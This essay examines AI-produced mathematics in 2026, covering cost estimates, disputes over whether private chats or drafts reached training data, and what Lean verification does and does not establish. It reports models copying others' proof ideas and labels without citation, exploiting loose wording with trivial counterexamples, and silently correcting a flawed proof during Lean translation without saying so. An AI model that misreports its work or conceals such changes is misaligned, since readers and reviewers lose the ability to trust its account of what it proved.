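On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families, each of which can hold a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimization problems, and a method for multiplying large matrices that is faster in principle.

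The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In the prompt, OpenAI told the model that it was meant to resolve the problem even if it was open, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

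| | Navier–Stokes, September | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | All open Millennium problems and a few others | About 4,000 |
| Agents on a successful problem | About 10,000 | Usually one |
| Compute for a successful result | About 130 billion output tokens | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro, on average |
| Staff involvement | Moved agents, passed on the Euler solution, pooled ideas | Usually one prompt |
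| Lean proof at release | Yes | 127 of the 372 families |

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%. That is generous, because some families report only partial progress on a problem, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. It had withdrawn three manuscripts by the time Zvi wrote. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 results had Lean proofs at release. Counting only those lowers the rate to about 3%.

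Failed attempts also use compute. If each used as much as a successful one, the whole exercise took about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 32 hours for each family of results. The true figure may be higher, since a model that finds a proof can stop while one that doesn't may keep going. OpenAI gave no price in dollars, but it estimated that the tokens for its ten August solutions cost about $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol prices, or $200 each. As a rough estimate, at $200 an attempt, 4,000 problems would cost $800,000, or about $2,150 for each October result including the failures.

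OpenAI is the only source for these figures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat the claim that OpenAI used one prompt to one agent as unverified until the company releases the model and others can replicate the results. If staff had run each problem 50 times without disclosing it, the results would still be true, but they would have cost much more to produce.

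### Where money matters and where the model does

If OpenAI sold access to the model, a mathematician could try an October-style problem with a few hours of compute. At a 9% success rate, trying seven such problems would give about an even chance of at least one result. Hardly any university could run the September search, which would mean spending $6.5 million on one question with no guarantee of an answer. Releasing the model would therefore be enough to put results like October's within outsiders' reach, but most still couldn't afford to pursue a result like Navier–Stokes.

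The Euler result lies between these extremes. It took 100 agents 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, compared with between 380,000 and 880,000 for Navier–Stokes, depending on whether the large group ran for the whole 88 hours or only after the Euler solution arrived. If the agents wrote at similar rates on both problems, the Euler proof would cost roughly $40,000 to $90,000 at Astra's prices, which a research grant could cover.

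As far as anyone knows, spending alone was not enough to get the Navier–Stokes result either. OpenAI launched the search partly because the new model had performed much better than its predecessors, and nobody has reported giving the problem to 10,000 copies of a public model. Without that experiment, it is impossible to say how much of the September result was due to the model and how much to the spending.

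Buckmaster and Alpöge's work is the nearest thing to a comparison. They used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with Astra only for writing up and checking, and Buckmaster paid for his group's tools out of research funds. On August 15, after most of a year of slow progress, they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They also told colleagues of an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. So two experts on an academic budget had come close to the prize problem before OpenAI started. This suggests that OpenAI's model and money enabled the last step, which took four days.

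### Public models on problems that internal models had solved

Giving a public model the problems that an internal one had solved would provide the clearest evidence about the model's contribution. The unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in May, has attracted the most such attempts. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements with about one percent more pairs for every doubling of the number of points, which the conjecture ruled out.

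Lin and colleagues ran their harness on this problem after the answer was public, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. In 15 rounds of exploration, the harness produced a 22-page draft built on the same central construction as OpenAI's solution. They describe the draft as "pursuing" a bound that would refute the conjecture, which is a weaker claim than having proved the bound.

Turning off the internet stopped the system from looking up the answer, but the people running it already knew that the conjecture was false, which is a big help. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports a list by the mathematician Thomas Bloom of four things a person would have needed to do to find the solution. They had to spend serious time on the problem, bet against Erdős by looking for a disproof, think of moving the grid into more complicated number systems, and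 know a specialized part of number theory. Anyone who asks a model for a counterexample has already done the second of these for it. The experiment is also weak evidence of what outsiders can afford, since Google's researchers ran it. The mathematician who got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the same disproof in the spring is better evidence, though he also knew that the conjecture was false.

One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), in which outside mathematicians checked and shortened the disproof, could more easily imagine a model that lacks essential mathematical abilities finding a counterexample than finding a proof. If that is right, a public model reproducing a disproof is weak evidence that public models could reproduce internal models' proofs.

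A good harness can make up for some of the difference between models. Lin and colleagues tested theirs on 300 theorems from computer science conferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30% of them alone and 54% inside the harness, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68% without one. Choosing between the proofs that two Gemini models produced in the harness raised Gemini's score to 71%. So extra compute let weaker models match a stronger one on this benchmark. However, an automated grader marked the proofs, and the theorems were already published, so some could have been in the models' training data.

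The attempt to reproduce OpenAI's ten August results used fewer hints. Harvey (2026) reports in *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that the public Claude Fable reproduced about half of them, working with full autonomy and no internet access from a generic prompt that Alpöge gave it. Other systems found some of the same answers, and *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) counts at least three independent machine-made counterexamples, from different laboratories, to one of the ten conjectures. At $200 a solution, money can't explain why OpenAI found the results first, and the internal model can't fully explain it either for the half or so that a public model reproduced.

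However, Alpöge knew that all ten could be solved. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not say how many. Harvey suggested that a credible test would set a list of open problems in advance and count every failure.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ran such a test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, picked 68 open conjectures that he judged both interesting and hard. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300, 72 hours and the same harness. A pre-release version of Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, although Sol costs about half as much as Astra and so could write about twice as much on the same budget.

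Astra's two successes out of 68 were probably not luck, because it solved the first conjecture in all six of its attempts and the second in all four, for less than $300 each time. The other models had only one attempt each and might have succeeded with more. Even so, this is the best evidence that an internal model could do something that public models of the time couldn't do at the same price. The advantage was brief, because Astra went on sale on September 3.

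More money helped Astra a little. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved three more of the 68, for a total of five. One of the three was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, and its first solution cost $405. Total spending rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000, and the average cost of a solution rose from $10,000 to at least $44,000. Adamczewski and Bloom also report that 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed. At this scale, at least, paying for more attempts tends not to help when a conjecture is beyond a model.

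Nobody has published a comparable test of the October results. Zvi quotes a user whose agents, running on Astra and other public models, had already solved some of the problems, and who wondered what share of them needed the internal model. Many departments could afford to find out, since the test would take a few hours of compute for each of the 372 families. The model would need to have finished training before October 6, so that it couldn't have learned the answers, and to run without internet access.

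Such a test would still favor OpenAI, because it would use only problems that the internal model got right. A public model might solve some of the roughly 3,600 problems that the internal model got wrong, and the test would miss those successes. OpenAI could fix this by publishing the list of problems its model failed, but it has not done so.

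## What labs know about the training data that outsiders do not

A public model that reproduces one of OpenAI's October results may have learned the answer in training, and so may the internal model that found the result first. If the internal model's training data contained the proof, or most of the idea behind it, the model was partly repeating somebody else's work, and its lead is smaller than the result suggests.

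Nobody can be certain that a model's result is new, or whose ideas it uses, without knowing what the model was trained on. Outsiders can often answer both questions by searching the published literature, but they can't search the other data a lab may train on, such as licensed text, material written by hired experts, and customers' conversations.

### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called this misleading because the answers were already on the internet. Weil deleted the post.

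Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, was best placed to spot the mistake. He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. According to Futurism's *Do the Math*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and the co-founder of another AI company asked for better peer review of such claims.

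Olson accused the model of passing off other people's answers as its own. Bloom's account is more favorable to GPT-5, since finding ten overlooked solutions is useful and the mistake was announcing them as discoveries. Either way, outsiders didn't need access to the model or its training data to correct the claim.

The correction was quick because there were only ten problems, all on one site whose owner was paying attention. Checking the 372 families of results from October takes specialists in many fields. One earlier paper is enough to show that a result is old, but a specialist who finds none may have missed a thesis or a paper that used different terms. A lab can also search everything its model trained on. Weil's post suggests that lab staff don't always do even the search that outsiders could do.

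### Ideas without their sources

A theorem can be new even if the main idea in its proof is not. In First Proof's June round, three AI systems solved Richard Schwartz's unpublished problem by adapting his published proof of a similar theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues report that several solutions reused his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H without citing his paper. They wrote that a human who submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism. The labels were strong evidence of copying, because a system that had produced the argument independently would have been unlikely to use the same four letters.

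Mathematicians had noticed the same pattern in OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May. One of them said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the proof did not credit very similar ideas in the literature. She said this would be professional malpractice for a human who knew of those papers.

The complaints grew louder in August, when OpenAI announced the ten results from Astra. One of them improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, and OpenAI's paper did not credit them.

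Another of the ten results was the first known non-sofic group. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. The key step in Astra's proof combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least a decade, but later corrected the wording.

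Miller accused OpenAI of deliberately disregarding earlier work. Missing citations alone don't show intent, since the academic teams in First Proof had nothing to gain from leaving Schwartz out, yet their systems did. But OpenAI's staff could have checked the literature before publishing, and the claim about a decade without progress appeared in the company's own announcement. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the non-sofic paper and blamed the publicity around it. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

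The way models learn may explain part of the problem. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that training slightly adjusts a model's parameters to reflect patterns in the text, and that the model keeps no copy of the text. A model can therefore learn a technique without learning where it came from. It then has to look up the source when it uses the technique, and First Proof's harnesses often failed at this despite attempts to check their citations.

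In September the 25 Fields medalists also blamed haste. Their letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, complained that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or cite earlier work. OpenAI then published its October manuscripts with procedures for revising them and adding citations, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Miller and others in his position can use these procedures to correct the record, but only for ideas that are in print. Schwartz and Miller could point to a published paper, whereas a mathematician whose idea exists only in a draft or a conversation with a chatbot can't easily prove they had it first.

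### The Navier–Stokes dispute

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been putting all the drafts of their project into Codex. The table gives the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Obtain a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| August 22 | Check the proof in Lean | |
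| August 28 | | Starts training the new model |
| September 1 | | Hears a rumor that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and starts its agents |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumor | The mathematician asks for details, to avoid competing, and offers compute |
| September 5 | | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 6 | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI staff twice | Completes its Lean check and proposes a coordinated announcement |
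| September 7 | Publish three results, with Buckmaster's account of the dispute | |
| September 8 | | Publishes its proof |
| September 9 | | Issues a stronger denial |

The pair's three results were blowups for the Euler equations and two related systems. One of those systems describes fluid in a porous material, and the other describes fluid whose density varies slightly. Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the papers, which the pair had wanted to spend weeks making readable.

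Alpöge works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Buckmaster describes their work as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. Even so, Anthropic stood to benefit from a scandal at OpenAI, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to release its result. Alpöge's job also makes the pair an imperfect example of outsiders. Buckmaster's statement lists the OpenAI models they used but not the versions of Claude.

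On September 6, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. By his account, OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He also wrote that Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author of a proposed paper and, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" TNW, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI disputes his account and that no independent account has emerged. OpenAI says it offered to recognize the pair's priority in a joint announcement because it believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes.

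Buckmaster stopped short of alleging that OpenAI had used their drafts. He wrote that he didn't know, and that he was accusing no one.

OpenAI's answers became firmer over two days. On September 8 it said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that it could not rule out that the pair's de-identified data (data without names or other personal identifiers) had helped. At a press briefing that day, Bubeck said OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its own models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The next evening, the company told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar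 Prize* quotes both company statements.

The two months go back to about July 9, so they include the August 15 breakthrough and the Lean check, the parts that would have been most useful to a competitor. But the pair had worked on the project for most of a year, and their earlier drafts could have contained the plan to replace the rough forces in earlier work with smooth ones. The statement also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's. OpenAI may have been so definite because usage data takes longer than two months to reach training, in which case it wouldn't have needed to look at Buckmaster's account.

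The proofs are ambiguous evidence. OpenAI's agents found a blowup for the Euler equations without any outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge's blowup needed one. One might expect a model that had absorbed the pair's drafts to start with the version they had solved. That favors OpenAI, as does its decision to set its agents on every version of the official Navier–Stokes problem. But the agents' Navier–Stokes proof did use a smooth force, and Scientific American described the method as similar to the pair's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", according to Axios.

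Both teams could also have taken the method from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had published the basic approach. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Similar proofs would be much stronger evidence of borrowing if no public source could explain the similarity.

### Thom's question

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at the Dresden University of Technology, had already raised the same issue about the non-sofic group. Thom co-wrote the 2019 paper that Astra's proof drew on. In the months before OpenAI's announcement, he and a colleague had used ChatGPT to try to extend his research with Gábor Kun of the Rényi Institute in Budapest.

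According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, soon after the announcement to ask whether the conversations were in the training data and whether the model could access them while working on the proof. On this, Sellke said only that it "did not happen".

In September, after OpenAI added its caveat about de-identified data to the Navier–Stokes announcement, Thom wrote that the company's earlier reply to him now seemed to have addressed only direct access, ignoring a distinction the company was now drawing. He called the reply misleading and, in retrospect, dishonest, and asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for it. OpenAI had not responded publicly by September 10.

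Thom was suspicious partly because Astra had taken an approach like his and Kun's, which most researchers thought less promising than methods from quantum information. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model can try many approaches quickly, including unpopular ones, while a mathematician must commit years to one. OpenAI also acknowledged that the result relied heavily on Thom and Kun's earlier work, according to a Ukrainian summary of The Verge's reporting, InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026). A step that appeared in both Astra's proof and Thom's chats, but nowhere in print, would be much stronger evidence that his chats were used. Thom has not claimed to have proof of that.

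### How a conversation could reach a model

The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* distinguishes three ways a private conversation could contribute to a model's result. A company could put the text of the conversation into the training data, let the model look it up while working on a problem, or train on something derived from it, such as ratings of the chatbot's answers. A truthful denial of any one of these would not rule out the others.

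Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, documented an example of derived data, using leaked documents to show that OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve the company's models. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor reads an excerpt, summarizes what the user wanted, and scores several possible replies from one to seven. Before the contractor reads the excerpt, a program called Privacy Filter tries to remove names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifying details.

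The reviewers mostly aim for changes in style, such as less flattery and fewer emojis, so a new mathematical idea is unlikely to enter a model through Project Lily. OpenAI may process other conversations differently. The Indian Express notes that the exact process for producing "de-identified data" is not public.

De-identification, however it is done, protects patients and customers better than it protects mathematicians because, as Thom put it, it may remove a name but not the content of an idea. A specialist could often guess who wrote an anonymous passage about an unusual approach, and a model could learn the approach without the author's name.

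According to the Czech article *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí* (Cnews.cz), the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users and off by default for business and university accounts. Turning it off affects only new conversations. Thom turned it off on June 29, about a month before the announcement, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used his earlier chats. Buckmaster did not say what kind of account he had.

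Vijay Keswani, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told The Indian Express that a company's terms may permit it to use a researcher's conversations without the researcher knowingly agreeing to help a competing project. He also asked whether it was fair for a company to see researchers' ideas and then use far greater computing power to reach the result first. If that happened, the labs' advantage would include their customers' ideas as well as their own models and money.

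### Dates and company records

The simplest evidence of whether a model learned from someone's draft is its data cut-off, the date of the latest material it trained on. A cut-off before the draft was written clears the company, but a later one doesn't show whether the draft was in the data. Outsiders can estimate a public model's cut-off by turning off its web search and asking it about dated events. This method doesn't reveal the cut-off for private usage data, which may be different, and outsiders can't use it on an internal model.

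The Navier–Stokes model also had no single training data cut-off, because it was still training while its agents worked. OpenAI would have to give a date for each source of data and each checkpoint. Dates are more helpful for judging whether the agents found Buckmaster and Alpöge's work online, because the pair published it on September 7, two days after the agents had finished.

OpenAI could learn much more from its training records. It could search the datasets behind each checkpoint for distinctive passages from Thom's chats, and search its logs for any occasion when the model looked up a user's conversation. De-identification makes this harder because staff can no longer search by the user's name, but they could still search for an unusual formula. Such a search might miss a contractor's summary or a set of ratings, so the company would also need to explain what it derives from conversations.

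Only the lab can run that search, and outsiders have few ways to make it do so. In November 2025 the New York Times was demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations as part of its lawsuit against OpenAI, which objected on privacy grounds in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). A court can force a company to open its records, but a mathematician would first need grounds to sue and enough money to do it. Conversation logs would also show only what users had typed, not whether the company had trained on it.

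The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported in March that only four developers, all of small or open-source models, had done so. Even a published summary would not settle a case like Thom's, because it would not list individual conversations.

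Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians should demand documentation of the Navier–Stokes result, including the training data, the prompts and when OpenAI gave them. He expects priority disputes to remain difficult because they involve the training data. The prompts and dates would be easier for a company to publish and would at least show how much of the mathematics its staff had supplied.

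### Testing the model itself

Outsiders who can't see the records can use a *membership test* to look for evidence in the model that a particular text was in its training data. Language models assign a probability to each successive token, and they tend to assign higher probabilities to passages they were trained on. The tester compares the probabilities for the suspected passage with those for similar passages that can't have been in the training data. If the suspected passage's probabilities are unusually high, that suggests the model was trained on it.

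These tests have often done little better than guessing on large models. They work best on text that appeared many times in the data, and a draft that appeared once among trillions of tokens has very little effect on the model. They could also wrongly flag a conventional proof, which may be easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. To run them, an outsider needs the model's probabilities, which companies rarely provide in full for their best models. And because the tests detect wording, they would miss an idea that the model had learned from a summary.

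A simpler variant is to give the model the beginning of a private text and see whether it continues word for word. The CyberSec Guru cites 2021 work in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered passages of training text from a language model this way. A long exact match with an unpublished draft would be very strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but the lack of a match would prove little, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data.

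Tracing works in the other direction, from the model's output back to the training text behind it. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace tool finds long word-for-word matches between its models' answers and their training data. Anyone can use it because the institute publishes the data. For ChatGPT or Claude, only the developer could run a tool like that. Such a tool would probably have caught the passages that First Proof's systems took line by line from Schwartz, but not an argument that the model had reworded.

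Researchers can also estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer by calculating how the answer would change if the model had trained slightly more or less on that example. This comes closer to identifying the source of an idea, but it requires the weights, the training data and a great deal of computing, and the results are approximate. In September 2026, Keswani judged that researchers lacked reliable tools to trace how a model arrived at an output.

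A more practical test may be to give the problem to a model that can't have seen the private text. OpenAI could run the non-sofic problem on a checkpoint that finished training before Thom began discussing the subject with ChatGPT. If that checkpoint found the same proof, his conversations were not needed to find it. If it failed, that could simply be because the older checkpoint is weaker.

Outsiders could run a similar test with a competitor's model, since Anthropic does not have Thom's ChatGPT history. Claude Fable reproduced about half of Astra's ten results, so private conversations with ChatGPT can't have been essential to those results, although OpenAI's model could still have benefited from the conversations. The test costs little to run on problems at this level, but no public model is known to have reproduced the Navier–Stokes proof.

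### Keeping ideas out of the data

Researchers can avoid the question by using a service that promises to keep no data, as First Proof's contributors did before the June round. The strongest model may not be available with that promise, though. Cnews.cz reports that since August OpenAI has offered business customers a mode that retains no prompts or answers sent through its API.

Customers can claim damages if a company breaks its contract with them, but they can't check whether it has deleted their text. TNW wrote that whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools for unpublished work depends on "believing the lab".

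Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't have to trust anyone else with their text. But these models are weaker, as the open-weight entry's score of zero in First Proof's October round suggests. An outside mathematician with a promising idea therefore has to choose between the best help available and complete secrecy, whereas lab staff can show an unpublished idea to their company's strongest model without showing it to a competitor.

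## Checking a result without the model that produced it

Outsiders can't search a lab's training data, but once the lab publishes a proof, they can check whether it is correct without using the model that produced it. The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with an unreleased Claude model. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean than people had ever written by hand. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct, which did not require the model. (Mathlib is the main public library of mathematics written in Lean.)

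### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it, both written as code. Lean turns the proof into a long chain of small steps, and a short program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones or from the axioms, the basic assumptions of the system. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code, so it works the same way on a student's homework and on the output of a secret model.

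The Lean and Mathlib communities checked four things. They confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, which was easy because the statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves matches the one in Mathlib. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

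Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks he ran on the day of the announcement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. If the theorems had relied on a missing step marked "sorry" or on an added axiom, Lean would have listed it as an extra assumption. A separate kernel written in Rust accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

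Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model helped write the proof. This would be a concern if nobody else had repeated them, but dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof file. The proof could still be wrong if every kernel had a bug that let the same error through. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the kernels come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, which makes this very unlikely.

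None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Until recently, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so anyone who was convinced by it also understood it. Lean lets people confirm a proof without understanding it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the result historic but expected the journey to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. Its prize rules require both correctness and broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

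A Lean check also doesn't show that a result is new, since the kernel would accept a proof copied from a textbook.

### A formal statement with the wrong meaning

The step that needs a human is confirming that the formal statement means what people think it means. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a paper words Fermat's Last Theorem like this: if *n* is greater than 2, there are no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* for which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, and for them the sentence is true. Lean starts them at 0. Someone who translated the sentence word for word would get a formal statement that is false, because

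0³ + 1³ = 1³.

Lean would accept a one-line disproof. The logic would be valid, but the disproof would be about a different statement, one that allows zero. Adding the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than 0 fixes this. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the translator added a condition that no number can meet, such as *n* being both greater than 2 and less than 2, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept an equally short proof.

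AI models already exploit loose wording of this kind, with or without Lean. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's public models 200 conjectures picked at random from recent mathematics papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Some of the counterexamples were cases the conjectures probably weren't meant to cover, such as the one-element group or a graph with a single point. The models sometimes explained how to reword a conjecture to rule out their own counterexample. No experts checked the answers, but a Lean check wouldn't have helped with these cases, since the counterexamples may well refute the conjectures as written.

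This is less of a danger for a famous problem whose formal version many people have examined. It was a real danger for OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, because the physicists had to judge a formal theorem that OpenAI itself had supplied. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), which contains the review committee's statements, reports that this theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

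Even so, people disagree about whether the theorem answers the official prize question. That question asks for a proof that the theory exists and a proof that it predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap. OpenAI's proof addresses the first part. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves only "weak existence", which the official description rules out unless the proof also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. Roughly, a proof of weak existence shows that successively better approximations have a limit, but not much about the limit itself.

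Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee judged OpenAI's model to have completed the first half. Committee member Arthur Jaffe wrote the official description with Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, who called the proof a "very important milestone". Lean can't settle this argument, because both sides can accept that the formal theorem follows from the axioms and still disagree about whether it is the right theorem.

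### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in September as a 166-page paper with a Lean proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI wrote the Lean version in 17 hours using GPT-6 Astra, not the internal model. Astra was already on sale, so a well-funded outsider with only the paper could have tried to produce a Lean proof too.

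Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and two colleagues then compared the two versions. Their paper, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), reported on October 6 that the Lean proof does not follow the argument in the written proof. They explain that an AI model translating a written proof into Lean drafts code, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. The model can therefore succeed with any valid proof of the right theorem, however far it strays from the original argument. If the written proof contains an error, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

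Lean can accept a formal version of a proof even when the written proof is wrong. One demonstration uses a school-level problem, which is to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A deliberately wrong proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². (At *x* = 0 the expression equals 1, but this product equals −1.) When a user asked ChatGPT, running Astra, to write that argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who heard that Lean had verified the proof would have wrongly concluded that the written version was sound.

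The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof are subtler. Lemma 8.6 reconstructs a function from its rate of change in one direction. To bound the first *m* derivatives of the result, the paper needs *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the Lean code needs *m* + 5. The Lean version is therefore a weaker statement and does not confirm the paper's lemma. The numbers differ because the two proofs sum different infinite series, one with terms that shrink like the third power and the other like the fourth. In a later step, which limits the effect of pressure, both the estimate and the argument behind it differ.

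Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be true, but that the lemmas in the paper still need the same peer review as any other proof. They do not say that the paper is wrong. Hansen accepts that the Lean proof solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, a German radio report, adds that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy.

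OpenAI's reply fits the evidence but concedes the main point. The company had described its code as "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate for the main theorem but not for Lemma 8.6. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to use the methods, because they will read the paper and not the code. Someone who borrows the four-derivative estimate for another problem relies on a step that Lean has not checked. In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side".

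Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every possible text faithfully. People can still check a particular paper, and a public model can help. In this case, the hard part was knowing which lemma to ask about. According to the German report, the team needed two weeks of detailed work to notice the mismatch, but when they asked Astra whether Lemma 8.6 matched its Lean version, it found the extra derivative in three minutes and 24 seconds.

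### Three ways to release a result

Outsiders can check only what a team publishes. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a paper showing that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. They stated in their files that the proof depended on a numerical certificate (a record of computed values) that they had not yet released. Until they released it, outsiders could check only part of the argument.

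OpenAI has handled its own releases in three different ways this year.

Before announcing the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, OpenAI privately asked a group of mathematicians, including Daniel Litt, Will Sawin and Timothy Gowers, to verify the proof. They then wrote up their views without the company's direct involvement. According to Scientific American, none of them saw the model's original output, only an edited version of its train of thought. This doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, because the argument was there to read. OpenAI chose the checkers, so their work was not independent verification, but anyone could repeat it afterwards. Sawin soon improved on the model's arrangement of points.

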